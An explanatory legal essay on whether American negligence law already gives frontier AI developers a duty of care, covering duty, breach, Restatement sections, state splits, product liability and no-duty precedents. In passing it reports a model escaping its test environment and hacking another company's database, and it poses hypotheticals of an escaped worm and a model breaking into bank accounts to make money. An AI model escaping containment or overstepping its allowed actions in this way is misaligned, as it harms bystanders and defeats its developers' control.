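# Does existing negligence law already bind frontier AI developers?

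## Negligence law and the question of duty

Under American negligence law, a person or company that carelessly injures someone has to pay for the injury. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs, even between strangers who have no contract. State judges made most of these rules case by case, and the rules apply to a new technology before any legislature addresses it. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes tort liability as "ambient": it applies unless a statute removes it, and no American statute does so for software in general.

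Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They face little ex ante regulation in the United States, meaning rules and oversight that apply before any harm occurs. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls that regulation "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main way of governing these companies until something stronger arrives. How much negligence law can govern them depends first on whether they have any legal obligation to be careful towards strangers, which lawyers call a duty.

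### The four elements

A claimant in a negligence suit has to prove four things, each to the standard of more likely than not. The defendant had a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the claimant. The defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. The breach caused the claimant's injury. And the injury is damage of a kind that courts compensate, usually harm to the body or to property. (Courts often turn away pure economic loss, financial loss that does not follow from either.)

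Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that some scholars count five elements of negligence because causation has two parts. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two must not be too remote or unforeseeable, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. Risky conduct alone gives nobody a claim. A driver who runs a red light and hits no one may get a ticket, but no one can sue him for negligence. Nor can anyone sue a company for negligence if it releases a dangerous model that injures no one.

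*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that courts decide whether a defendant breached the duty of reasonable care by considering the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. The standard is objective. According to Choi, an AI engineer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and following industry practice would not be enough if the whole industry were too lax. But nobody would expect the engineer to have adopted research published only a month earlier.

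Juries usually decide breach, causation and the amount of damages. Breach goes to the jury if reasonable minds can differ on whether the defendant was careful enough, as Steenson (2023) notes in a study of how states treat duty. A judge may decide one of these questions instead only if no reasonable jury could reach the opposite conclusion, which is a demanding test. Duty, however, is a question of law for the judge, who usually decides it for a whole class of cases and may weigh public policy.

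This division matters because of the order in which a lawsuit proceeds. Once the claimant has filed a complaint, the defendant can immediately ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would entitle the claimant to a remedy. A judge can often decide the duty question at this stage because the answer does not depend on what the company's engineers knew or did. If there is no duty, the suit ends, however careless the defendant was. If there is a duty, and the complaint has no other fatal gap, the case moves on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide.

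Getting to discovery probably matters more against an AI developer than against most defendants. The evidence of carelessness would be internal test results and staff messages, which outsiders have few ways of seeing before a court orders the company to produce them. Getting that far also helps the plaintiff in settlement talks. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) observes that most viable tort claims settle before judgment. A claim that has survived a motion to dismiss is worth more in a settlement than one that might still be dismissed.

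A ruling on duty also affects more cases than a jury's finding that a company took enough care, which resolves one dispute. In a no-duty rule, a court holds that a whole class of defendants, victims or losses falls outside the duty of care. Choi calls this a "blanket judgment". Courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have valid driving licences. Where that is the rule, a dealer who doesn't ask is not liable in negligence, even if asking would have been easy.

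### The general duty and its exception

For much of the common law's history, a claimant had to show a specific relation to the defendant that carried an obligation of care, nearly the reverse of today's starting point. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American torts casebook, mentions the English case *Heaven v. Pender* (1883) as one of the places lawyers trace the change to. A judge in that case reasoned that a duty arises whenever any sensible person would recognise that his carelessness would endanger someone else or their property.

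The standard modern statement of the general duty of care is section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in the volume on physical and emotional harm that the American Law Institute published in 2010. The Institute is a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers that restates the case law as a set of rules. Under section 7(a), anyone whose conduct "creates a risk of physical harm" ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care. The claimant does not have to be a customer or anyone the defendant has heard of.

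Under the exception in Section 7(b), a court may hold in exceptional cases that the defendant has no duty, or a modified one, if it can articulate a principle or policy that justifies denying or limiting liability in a particular class of cases. The court must state its reason openly, and the reason must apply to a class of cases. A judge who merely thinks that a particular AI developer behaved well enough should therefore leave the question of breach to the jury.

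Much depends on the phrase "creates a risk". Under section 37, a neighbouring provision, the default is the opposite, and courts are to presume no duty where the defendant's conduct did not create the risk. That is why a passer-by need not rescue a drowning stranger. Yet the Restatement never defines what it means to create a risk, as the torts scholar Stapleton (2009) complains. The meaning is clear enough when a driver hits a pedestrian. But when a criminal uses a model that a company published, one could describe the company either as having created a danger or as having failed to stop somebody else's, and whether courts presume a duty depends on which description they adopt.

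A Restatement is persuasive rather than binding, so state judges can adopt a section or ignore it. Tort law therefore differs from state to state, and Steenson found that courts have responded to section 7 in different ways. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted it in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) and ruled that the foreseeability of a risk no longer bears on duty, and that whoever decides the facts considers it later, as part of breach. Courts in some other states still weigh foreseeability when deciding duty, and some have rejected the Restatement's approach outright.

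Arizona's supreme court is among those that have refused to presume a duty of care. The family of a man who died of mesothelioma sued his father's employer, blaming asbestos that the father had carried home on his work clothes decades earlier. The court held that the claimant must establish a duty, either from a special relationship (a tie between the two parties that creates a duty the law would not otherwise impose) or from public policy, which Arizona judges look for mainly in statutes. The family could show neither, so they lost without a jury deciding whether the employer had been careless. A person harmed by an AI model who never used it and has no contract with its developer would start from a similar position in Arizona and from a much better one in Iowa.

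Even in Iowa, the presumption does not guarantee a trial. A separate opinion in a 2013 Iowa Supreme Court case described an earlier suit over electrical work that ended at summary judgment, partly because the defendant had created no risk of physical harm under section 7(a).

Some courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen danger to the particular victim. In the classic case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a set of scales injured a woman on a station platform after railway guards some way off knocked a parcel of fireworks from a passenger's arms. New York's highest court rejected her claim. Choi expects AI developers to make a similar argument about distant victims of models they offer to the public. He adds that other courts may prefer to treat this as a question of proximate cause, which would usually leave it to the jury.

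### How a developer could injure a stranger

A model consists of its weights, a very large array of numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. A frontier developer can endanger strangers when it releases a model, when it tests or uses the model internally, and when it stores the weights.

Companies can release a model in several ways. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights, and people send requests to the model through a website or a programming interface. The company can watch for suspicious use, correct the model and cut people off. In an open release, the company posts the weights on the internet and cannot take them back. Anyone with modest technical skill can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Other arrangements fall between the two and give trusted groups access first, so that, for instance, operators of critical infrastructure can repair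 weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

Unreleased models can also cause harm. Developers run their strongest models in-house, mainly to speed up their own research. In a 2024 hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers testing a model's abilities prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. Ramakrishnan cites an actual incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked another company's database. Product liability theories that depend on a sale do not easily fit such cases, but the general duty applies to conduct, whether or not anything was sold.

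Storage is the least visible of the three. Weights are files, and insiders, criminals or foreign governments may try to steal them. If they succeed, the developer loses control of the model much as it would after an open release, but without having chosen to.

The type of harm at these points also varies. Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with a model's help. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* recounts Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to compromise American government systems. Malfunction is harmful behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended. For example, a user tells a model to make money, and it breaks into bank accounts to do so. Theft of the weights usually leads to misuse, but the carelessness is then poor security, and the culprit is someone the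 developer never offered the model to.

Courts often hold that a defendant has no duty to prevent third parties from doing harm, though Choi lists exceptions, including cases where the defendant actively increased the danger. A developer can invoke that rule when a criminal or a thief used its model to do the harm. It has a much weaker basis for doing so when the model itself malfunctioned, and Choi is unpersuaded by the argument that the model should count as an intervening actor.

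Contract is unlikely to protect a developer from claims by non-users. A company can sometimes limit its duty by agreement, but the duty does not come from an agreement. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, it is owed to everyone whom the company's activities foreseeably put at risk. Most of those people will never have accepted any terms of service.

### Two meanings of "already binds"

The claim that negligence law already binds frontier AI developers can mean that they owe a legal duty of care, so a court would let a suit go forward. It can also mean that the law changes how they behave, leading them to test more, release later or spend more on security because they might have to pay damages. People who argue about AI liability often switch between these meanings without saying so.

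A duty that clearly exists may still have little effect if victims cannot prove breach or if the damages would exceed everything the company owns. A doubtful duty can have a real effect, since a cautious company may prefer to take precautions rather than find out in court what the law is. Ramakrishnan suspects that exposure to tort suits is part of why much of the industry takes some of these risks seriously, though he says only "perhaps", and it would be hard to separate fear of lawsuits from worry about reputation or sincere concern.

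Three views dominate the debate. The first is that the general duty already covers frontier developers and protects non-users as well as customers. Van der Merwe and colleagues take this view, as does RAND's 2024 report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, which Ramakrishnan also co-wrote. Others expect courts to adopt no-duty rules for whole classes of AI harm, much as some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse of their guns. A third group accepts the duty but doubts that it restrains anyone because, as the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in the magazine Noema, a developer is liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. Some critics of negligence would replace it with strict liability, so that developers pay regardless of how much care they took.

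According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, has a project on the subject. The project's reporters, the scholars who draft the text, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan.

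## The case that the general duty already covers AI developers

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, wrote or co-wrote the three works that argue most fully for an existing duty. He wrote the RAND report with two co-authors, the 2024 article with van der Merwe and one other colleague, and the 2026 article alone. Their shared conclusion therefore largely reflects one scholar's view. In October 2024, the American Law Institute (ALI) approved a project to identify principles "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines", and the project's participants include Ramakrishnan and James Anderson of RAND. If ALI eventually endorses the duty, judges may well give that weight, but the endorsement will not be wholly independent of these works.

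### The RAND primer

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) describes the basic features of tort law and explains what they mean for a developer whose model inflicts large-scale harm, or whose model somebody else uses to inflict it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the report as a primer for AI developers, policymakers and other readers without legal training.

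Over 65 pages, they analyze the main legal doctrines in turn and apply them to AI development. RAND lists a chapter on negligence that covers duty, breach, causation, misuse by third parties, and how juries decide and parties settle. Later chapters cover product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, public nuisance, the First Amendment, and Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online platforms from liability for content they host. This kind of analysis predicts what judges will do by reasoning from older cases, and in 2024 there were hardly any decisions about general-purpose models to check the predictions against.

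Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey conclude that developers "face considerable liability exposure" under existing law, particularly if they build or release models without rigorous safety procedures. They base this on the general duty of care, which they say applies to AI developers by default and would still apply even if no legislature or agency ever wrote a liability rule for AI. Under this duty, a company can incur liability through carelessness in developing, testing, storing or deploying a model.

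Their practical advice covers the same stages. During development, a company should fine-tune the model (train it further on selected material) to limit unsafe behaviour. It should test for dangerous capabilities, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It should protect stored weights with strong information security. On release, it should install safeguards that are reasonably hard to defeat and choose a form of release that gives outsiders little chance to remove them. If people use the model through the company's own interface, the company should watch for dangerous use and step in.

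All of these precautions bear on whether a company breached its duty of care, and none of them removes the duty. A company that took every one could still be sued, but it would have a much better chance of persuading a jury that it had been careful.

The advice matters because courts look to industry custom. If most companies in an industry take a certain precaution, a court will typically treat the failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence. A company that skips a common precaution would be wise to have a comparably rigorous substitute. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but ordinarily treat compliance with regulation only as evidence of care, not as a safe harbor.

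The more precautions the leading companies take, the more a court is likely to expect of the others. For this reason, the RAND paper recommends that safety-minded companies publish their procedures and turn them into formal industry standards. This would let the industry define much of its own duty, although, as Choi pointed out, a whole industry can be too lax, and following its customs is then no excuse.

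The RAND authors are much less sure how courts will apply the duty. Complicated rules determine which state's law governs a dispute, depending partly on where the harm occurred. Lay juries must then apply the broad standard of reasonable care to unfamiliar technology. After a large incident, a developer might have to defend suits in many states under different rules, and the damages could bankrupt it. Given the cost and risk of fighting, the company or its insurer would often have good reason to settle before any verdict.

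Misuse produces the most uncertainty. According to the RAND paper, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to do harm if that possibility was reasonably foreseeable, but some in practice require the harm to have been especially easy to foresee. People already debate the misuse of AI openly and leading developers already guard against it, which would help a claimant show foreseeability, but the novelty of many of the risks would help the company. Some courts may reject these claims even where misuse was foreseeable, as has happened in suits over guns. The paper says it would not be surprising if the states split.

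They think the uncertainty could make some developers too cautious while others neglect the legal risk altogether, and they suggest that legislators may want to clarify the rules. In their view, developers already owe this duty, and a new statute would make it clearer and easier to predict.

### The argument step by step

The primer and the later works rely on the same chain of reasoning:

1. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others has a duty to take reasonable care against it.
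2. Developing, testing, storing and releasing a frontier model is conduct of that kind.
3. No statute and no settled no-duty rule exempts the companies that do it.
4. Those companies therefore have a duty of care now, and no legislature has to act first.

The standard modern rule is that risky conduct carries a duty, and an opponent could defeat it only state by state. Arizona's courts reject the rule, but that may give a developer only limited protection. The RAND report addresses large-scale harm, and a computer worm that spreads across the country damages property in many states. Victims in Iowa could probably rely on the duty under Iowa law, even though Arizona rejects it. A company that releases a model nationally therefore has to plan for the states whose law is least favourable to it.

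Whether AI development creates a risk is partly a question of fact, and developers have supplied much of the evidence. Ramakrishnan cites the voluntary commitments of September 2023, in which companies promised the White House that they would test for ways their systems could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development". In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them could. After such statements, a frontier developer would struggle to argue in court that its work puts nobody at risk.

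A developer could still deny that it created the danger. If a court accepted that the developer had merely failed to stop a terrorist from using its model, the presumption against a duty in section 37 of the Restatement would defeat the argument that the general duty covers misuse.

Congress has written special liability rules for other industries. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up a liability and mandatory insurance regime for civilian nuclear power. Ramakrishnan identifies nothing comparable for frontier AI, and some of the state laws he cites tend to support liability. A 2025 California law bars defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously. Another California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, includes a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care" in proportion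 to the foreseeable risks, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act has a similar finding. These findings give nobody a right to sue, but they suggest that legislators who have looked at the industry expect it to be careful, and they are hard to read as an exemption from the general duty.

RAND's primer devotes a chapter to two other defences. Developers could claim the protection of Section 230, but the obvious reply is that a model generates its own text rather than hosting what other people write. They could also argue that a model's output is speech under the First Amendment, which would limit liability even where tort law recognised a duty. Both defences fit best where the harm came from something a model told a user. They offer little to a company that let someone steal its weights, or whose test model escaped and damaged other people's machines.

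The lack of a settled rule exempting AI developers from the general duty is easier to show, but it is weaker evidence that the duty covers them, because courts had had few chances to adopt such a rule as of May 2024. That month, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose frontier models.

Courts have exempted other businesses. Ramakrishnan quotes an official comment to section 19 of the Restatement, which covers conduct that is risky because other people may misbehave. The comment gives the examples of roadside displays that distract drivers and shops that sell cars or guns. Some drivers will foreseeably crash and some buyers will foreseeably misuse what they bought, yet the comment describes simply sending such claims to juries as "troublesome". On this view, a judge should first consider, as a question of duty, whether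 public policy allows this category of claim. A developer's lawyers would argue that releasing a general-purpose model is the same sort of ordinary commerce. The claimant would answer that OpenAI has publicly warned that its products could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that most shops give no such warning about their goods.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that no exemption exists. That claim is also the most open to change, because a state's highest court could create a no-duty rule for that state in a single decision, and Congress could create an exemption for the whole country.

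The lack of an exemption helps a victim when the developer created the danger. When the developer merely failed to stop a criminal, the absence of earlier rulings favours the developer instead. The argument is therefore strong for malfunctions, escapes from testing and other harm that a developer's own conduct causes directly. It is weaker for misuse, where it is still unsettled whether the developer created the danger or merely failed to stop a criminal.

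If the premises hold, the general duty of care already covers AI developers, but only for physical harm and only in states that accept the premises. The argument does not establish the other elements of negligence, such as breach and causation.

### Strangers and foreseeable danger

In an article on the legal website Lawfare, van der Merwe and colleagues describe a duty that protects non-users, but only those "foreseeably put at risk" by the company's activities. On this wording, a company owes no duty to a person whose danger it could not have foreseen.

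The Restatement's version has no such limit, since it treats foreseeability as part of breach. Suppose a computer worm escapes from a company's laboratory and ruins the machines at a small clinic two thousand miles away. Under the Restatement, the clinic can establish a duty by showing that the company's conduct created a risk of physical harm. In a state that weighs foreseeability when deciding duty, a judge could dismiss the claim on the ground that nobody would have expected the worm to reach the clinic. The company might well lose that argument, given how worms spread, but it could raise it before discovery.

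Besides the escaped worm and the model that breaks into bank accounts, the article gives a hypothetical case of misuse. A company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. He could not have done this without the model, and reasonably effective safeguards would have prevented it.

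Van der Merwe and colleagues think it "plausible" that the company is liable in all three cases. That is a cautious conclusion, given that in the misuse case they assume the company was careless and the harm would not have happened without that carelessness. A real claimant would have to prove both with the company's own documents. With both assumed, mainly duty and proximate cause remain in doubt.

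The bank case is weaker than it appears because money taken from an account may count as pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that negligence law imposes a duty to guard against such loss only in narrow circumstances.

The three authors expect many courts to hear claims against developers over misuse in general. The modern trend is to hold that foreseeable misuse does not break the causal chain between the company's carelessness and the injury. But the authors also call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept" and accept that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable when they really think liability would be unfair.

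None of this means that they want to rely on tort law alone. If forced to choose, they would probably choose regulation over it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deserves the leading role because it directly addresses the main policy problem of frontier AI. Weil, who is not their co-author, disagrees with them about how large a role tort law should have, but he accepts that a developer can already be liable in negligence.

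### Support from other scholars

Choi, like Weil an independent commentator writing on Lawfare, argued that courts "don't need to wait for legislation" before allowing negligence claims against AI developers. He wrote this while technology leaders were opposing a California bill on AI liability. If he was right, defeating the bill would not have freed anyone from negligence law. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* expresses wariness of people who would use liability to push AI companies into a "race to the top" on safety, but it still treats tort law as the default.

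Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, also at Yale Law School, make a different argument for negligence in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They reason that AI systems create risks but do not have intentions as humans do, so legal rules that depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind fit them badly. They argue that the law should instead hold the people and companies that design and use these systems to an objective standard. Ramakrishnan quotes their view that a negligence approach "offers the flexibility needed to respond to emerging challenges". Their paper is mainly an argument about which standard suits AI, not a survey of what state courts require. Ayres and Balkin did not co-write Ramakrishnan's article, but he thanks them for their suggestions on it.

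*Liability for harms from AI systems* (2024), another RAND publication, also applies American tort law to AI, but it is not fully independent of the primer because Gregory Smith co-wrote both.

Someone can trust existing tort law to handle AI without trusting negligence in particular. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) examines the argument that AI needs no special legal treatment because it is essentially like the other new technologies since the First Industrial Revolution. The traditional doctrines she considers include foreseeability, proximate cause, and market share liability, under which courts divide damages among manufacturers when a victim cannot show whose product did the harm. Ramakrishnan lists a 2020 article by Lior among the proposals for strict liability.

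According to Ramakrishnan, writers who would replace negligence appear to outnumber its defenders significantly. Matthew Scherer, for example, proposed in 2016 that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI that a specialised agency has not certified as safe. But these writers are mostly arguing about what the law should be. Their views don't necessarily count against the claim that negligence law already binds developers, because a scholar can think negligence a poor rule for AI and still expect a judge to apply it.

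### What negligence reaches and product liability may miss

In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan claims that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that currently "clearly applies to AI developers". Other kinds may also apply, but less clearly.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is one possible basis for holding AI developers liable. Courts impose it on people who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, judges weigh how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Only a few firms train frontier models, and the risks could be unusually large, so a court might conceivably add AI development to the list of such activities. But courts rarely add to that list, and they typically do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object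 it no longer possesses.

Product liability, the body of rules on injuries from defective products, is a more serious rival. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of standards, some close to negligence, that varies considerably from state to state, though people often call it strict. A claimant must first persuade the court that a model is a product. In 2024 they thought that software usually did not count as one unless it came inside a physical product. Ramakrishnan wrote two years later that no state court had clearly resolved whether software was a product or a service.

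Ramakrishnan thinks product liability would leave many injuries uncovered even if every state decided that models are products, because it requires both a commercial sale or distribution and a defect. The general duty requires neither.

| Source of the harm | General duty of care | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| A commercially released model malfunctions | Covers careless design, testing and release | Possible, if the state treats the model as a product and it is defective |
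| The developer posts the weights for free download | Covers the decision to release | Often unavailable, for lack of a commercial sale or distribution |
| The developer uses or tests the model in-house | Covers the way it does so | Unavailable, because the company has supplied nothing to anyone |
| A thief takes the weights | Covers careless security | Unavailable, because the company did not distribute them |
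| The developer hands a dangerous model that works properly to an unsuitable customer | Covers the choice of customer | Unlikely, because the model has no defect |

Recent events have made the row on in-house use the hardest to ignore. When the OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July 2026, it attacked a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a suit, Hugging Face would be a bystander to OpenAI's test. It could claim that OpenAI ran the test carelessly, but it could not easily claim that a product was defective, because the harm did not come from anything OpenAI had sold. The negligence claim would also be in difficulty if a court held that an intrusion into a database is not damage to property. More such cases are likely as in-house use grows, and Ramakrishnan suggests that some developers might one day have their models trade on financial markets.

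Product liability can also misdirect a jury because it focuses on the finished product, while a developer's carelessness may lie in its procedures. The developer may have skipped a test, ignored a warning from its own staff or failed to monitor suspicious accounts. Product liability also gives special attention to consumers. One common test of a defective design is whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect. Some customers may expect a model to help with hacking whenever asked, so the model could pass this test despite the harm to the owners of the hacked systems. Ramakrishnan prefers a rule under which the interests of everyone affected count from the start.

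He describes general-purpose models as "polymathic and protean". The same model can write software, discuss an illness and carry out a long plan on the internet, and other companies can adapt it for their own purposes. The specialised branches of tort law each rest on assumptions about what caused an injury and how it reached the victim. A model with so many uses will often not fit those assumptions, but the general duty rests only on the assumption that someone's conduct endangered someone else.

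This is a good argument that the duty covers developers, but a victim suing in negligence must also prove carelessness. Product liability is attractive because some of its rules don't require that proof. Ramakrishnan acknowledges the problem and wants courts to ease the burden when a model has plainly malfunctioned. He also wants them to extend the duty to certain economic and emotional injuries that it now leaves out. He thinks extending product liability to models may be justified on balance, though the case is less comfortable than many scholars suppose. Victims will usually not have to choose between negligence and product liability, since they can plead both.

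### Strict liability and the problem of misuse

Ramakrishnan's case against a general rule of strict liability begins with misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. He imagines another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay in both cases merely because its useful product also helped a criminal. He believes virtually all courts would refuse to impose such liability.

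Ramakrishnan gives a similar example that doesn't involve a crime. A developer gives a university a copy of its model, the university carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. The university may be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would also hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to suspect that the university would be negligent. A rule that held developers liable in such cases would discourage them from sharing models with hospitals and universities, and the public would lose benefits that earn the developer nothing. A court applying negligence law can consider those benefits because it asks whether supplying the model was reasonable.

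He adds that such varied harms are hard to insure against. The maker of a narrow system, such as one that reads medical scans, can roughly predict what might go wrong, but a frontier developer has to consider nearly everything people do with computers. California's supreme court relied on a similar concern in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), where the defendant's component was sound but the products people used with it were dangerous. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknown hazards of every such product.

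That case poses a problem for the view that the general duty already covers developers because, as Ramakrishnan notes, the court rejected negligence liability as well as strict liability. A frontier developer whose model another company has built into its own product could argue that it made a sound component and should be treated the same way. Ramakrishnan's worries about insurance and lost benefits could then persuade a judge to narrow the duty of care, although he raises them to defend negligence.

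Ramakrishnan accepts much of this. He writes that in many contexts courts may have to limit or tailor the presumptive duty to address those worries, and he counts it as an advantage of negligence that they can. But he rejects a complete exemption. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that only specific applications of a technology should give rise to liability, and never the general-purpose model underneath. Ramakrishnan calls the position that developers should face no liability at all for enabling misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". Courts could adopt many positions between that one and a duty that covers every foreseeable misuse, and he leaves it to others to say which they should choose.

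## The case that courts will limit the duty

A court could accept that an AI developer was careless and that the injury was foreseeable, and still hold that the developer had no duty of care, because courts decide duty partly on policy grounds. American courts have refused to recognise a duty where too many people could sue, where the harm came through words, or where a jury would have had to second-guess difficult technical decisions. A disaster involving a frontier model could have all three features.

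Few scholars have defended no-duty rules for physical harm on a large scale. The academics who favour limits write mostly about false or harmful statements. The rest of the argument comes largely from defence lawyers and business groups in lawsuits against other industries, and it applies to AI only by analogy. Richard Epstein, a prominent law professor, filed a brief supporting the defendant in the most important recent case, which concerned HIV drugs, but he did so as a lawyer for the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank. But judges also reason by analogy, and several of the precedents favour developers.

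### Duty as a policy decision

California's courts explain more fully than most how policy affects whether a duty exists. Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a case about a guest who hurt his hand on a broken tap in an apartment, the state's supreme court said that judges may make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them, and it listed seven considerations for judges to weigh.

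Justice Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, sorts these factors into two groups. Three concern foreseeability: whether this kind of conduct is likely to cause this kind of harm, how certain it is that the claimant was injured, and how closely the conduct is connected to the injury. The other four concern policy: how blameworthy the conduct is, whether liability would prevent future harm, how much a duty would burden defendants and the community, and whether affordable insurance is available. Policy can defeat a claim "no matter how foreseeable the risk", as the court wrote in 1988.

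The court has refused a duty in several cases of serious bodily injury. In one, a church told visitors to park across a busy road and a car hit one of them. In another, a garbage truck startled a horse, which threw its rider. In a third, a customer collapsed in a Target store that had no defibrillator. These cases have little in common with one about a frontier model, but they involved the kind of harm that the general duty is supposed to cover.

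Judges apply the *Rowland* factors to a whole category of conduct. An email in which an engineer urges his managers to delay a release could therefore be strong evidence of breach but would have little bearing on duty.

The decision to limit the duty depends heavily on whether the judge describes the category of conduct as releasing a general-purpose model or as releasing one that tests had shown to be dangerous. California judges are supposed to describe it fairly broadly, which probably helps developers.

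Courts judge foreseeability by what people could have known when the defendant acted, but they assess the burden of a duty by looking ahead. A judge ruling in 2029 on a model from 2026 would ask what developers could foresee in 2026 and what burden a duty would impose on them from 2029 onwards.

Courts elsewhere use other lists, or none, but even Iowa's judges can still refuse a duty on policy grounds.

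### Too many claimants

In July 1977 most of New York City lost power. On the second day Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant whose building had lost its running water, fell on the dark stairs on his way to get water from the basement. He sued his landlord and the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, which a jury in an earlier case had found grossly negligent in causing the blackout.

New York's highest court held in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) that Con Edison owed no duty of care to a tenant who fell on dark stairs in his apartment building during a blackout. The tenant, Strauss, bought the electricity for his own apartment, but the landlord bought it for the common areas, including the stairs. The court limited the duty to people with a contract for the supply in question because it feared that liability to everyone else in the city would be crushing.

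If a court treated AI the same way, non-users would have almost no negligence claims. A developer whose model brought down a hospital network might be liable only to its own subscribers.

*Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) is in some ways a more worrying precedent for claimants than New York's blackout ruling, because California starts from a general duty and the New York ruling did not. Robert Kuciemba worked on a building site in San Francisco during the COVID-19 pandemic. He alleged that his employer ignored the local health order by bringing in workers from another site where they might have caught the virus. He fell ill and infected his wife, who spent weeks in hospital on a respirator.

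The California Supreme Court held that employers have no duty to prevent the spread of COVID-19 to their workers' households, even though it accepted that an employer could plainly foresee such infections. The possible claimants ran into the millions, and the court thought the threat of so many suits could close businesses and disrupt essential services.

One careless release of a model could also injure millions of people at once. No court could try all their claims individually, and the damages might be "out of proportion to fault", a concern for which Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero cites *Kuciemba* in a separate opinion in the *Gilead* case. The American Tort Reform Association's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases, Gilead Sciences v. Superior Court* (2024), a summary of the lobby group's brief, argues similarly that a new duty on drug companies would flood the courts with speculative claims and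 raise prices.

But courts have often recognised a duty despite a large number of potential victims. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), California's supreme court considered much the same facts as the Arizona case about asbestos on a father's work clothes and reached the opposite result. It held that employers must take reasonable care not to expose workers' households to asbestos. It addressed the fear of endless claims by limiting the duty to people who lived with the worker, rather than rejecting it altogether.

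In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017) the same court held that the maker of a brand-name drug had a duty to warn even patients who had taken only another company's generic copy. Federal law required the generic's label to copy the brand-name label, so an adequate warning on the brand-name label would protect patients taking either drug at no extra cost. A developer might be in a comparable position if other companies had to reproduce its safety instructions, though nothing requires that today.

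Opioids are an example on a national scale. In 2019, in Rhode Island's suit against Purdue Pharma, a state judge ruled that the company had a duty to use reasonable care in making, marketing and distributing these drugs. Groban treats that case as a traditional claim about a dangerous product and says his own decision does not affect such claims.

*Kesner* also offers a good answer to the fear of crushing liability. The court said the burden that matters most is the cost of taking care, not the cost of paying damages for failing to. A company's potential damages rise with each additional victim, but the cost of a secure test environment stays the same. A no-duty rule triggered by the number of victims would also be strange, because a company that hurt fifty people would pay while one that hurt five million might not. In *Strauss*, a dissenting judge objected that the majority had accepted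 the danger of ruinous liability without making Con Edison prove it.

*Strauss* also differs from the likely AI cases. The blackout left people without a service, whereas an escaped computer worm does its damage directly. Con Edison had to supply the whole city, but a frontier developer can choose its customers and decide when a model is ready for release.

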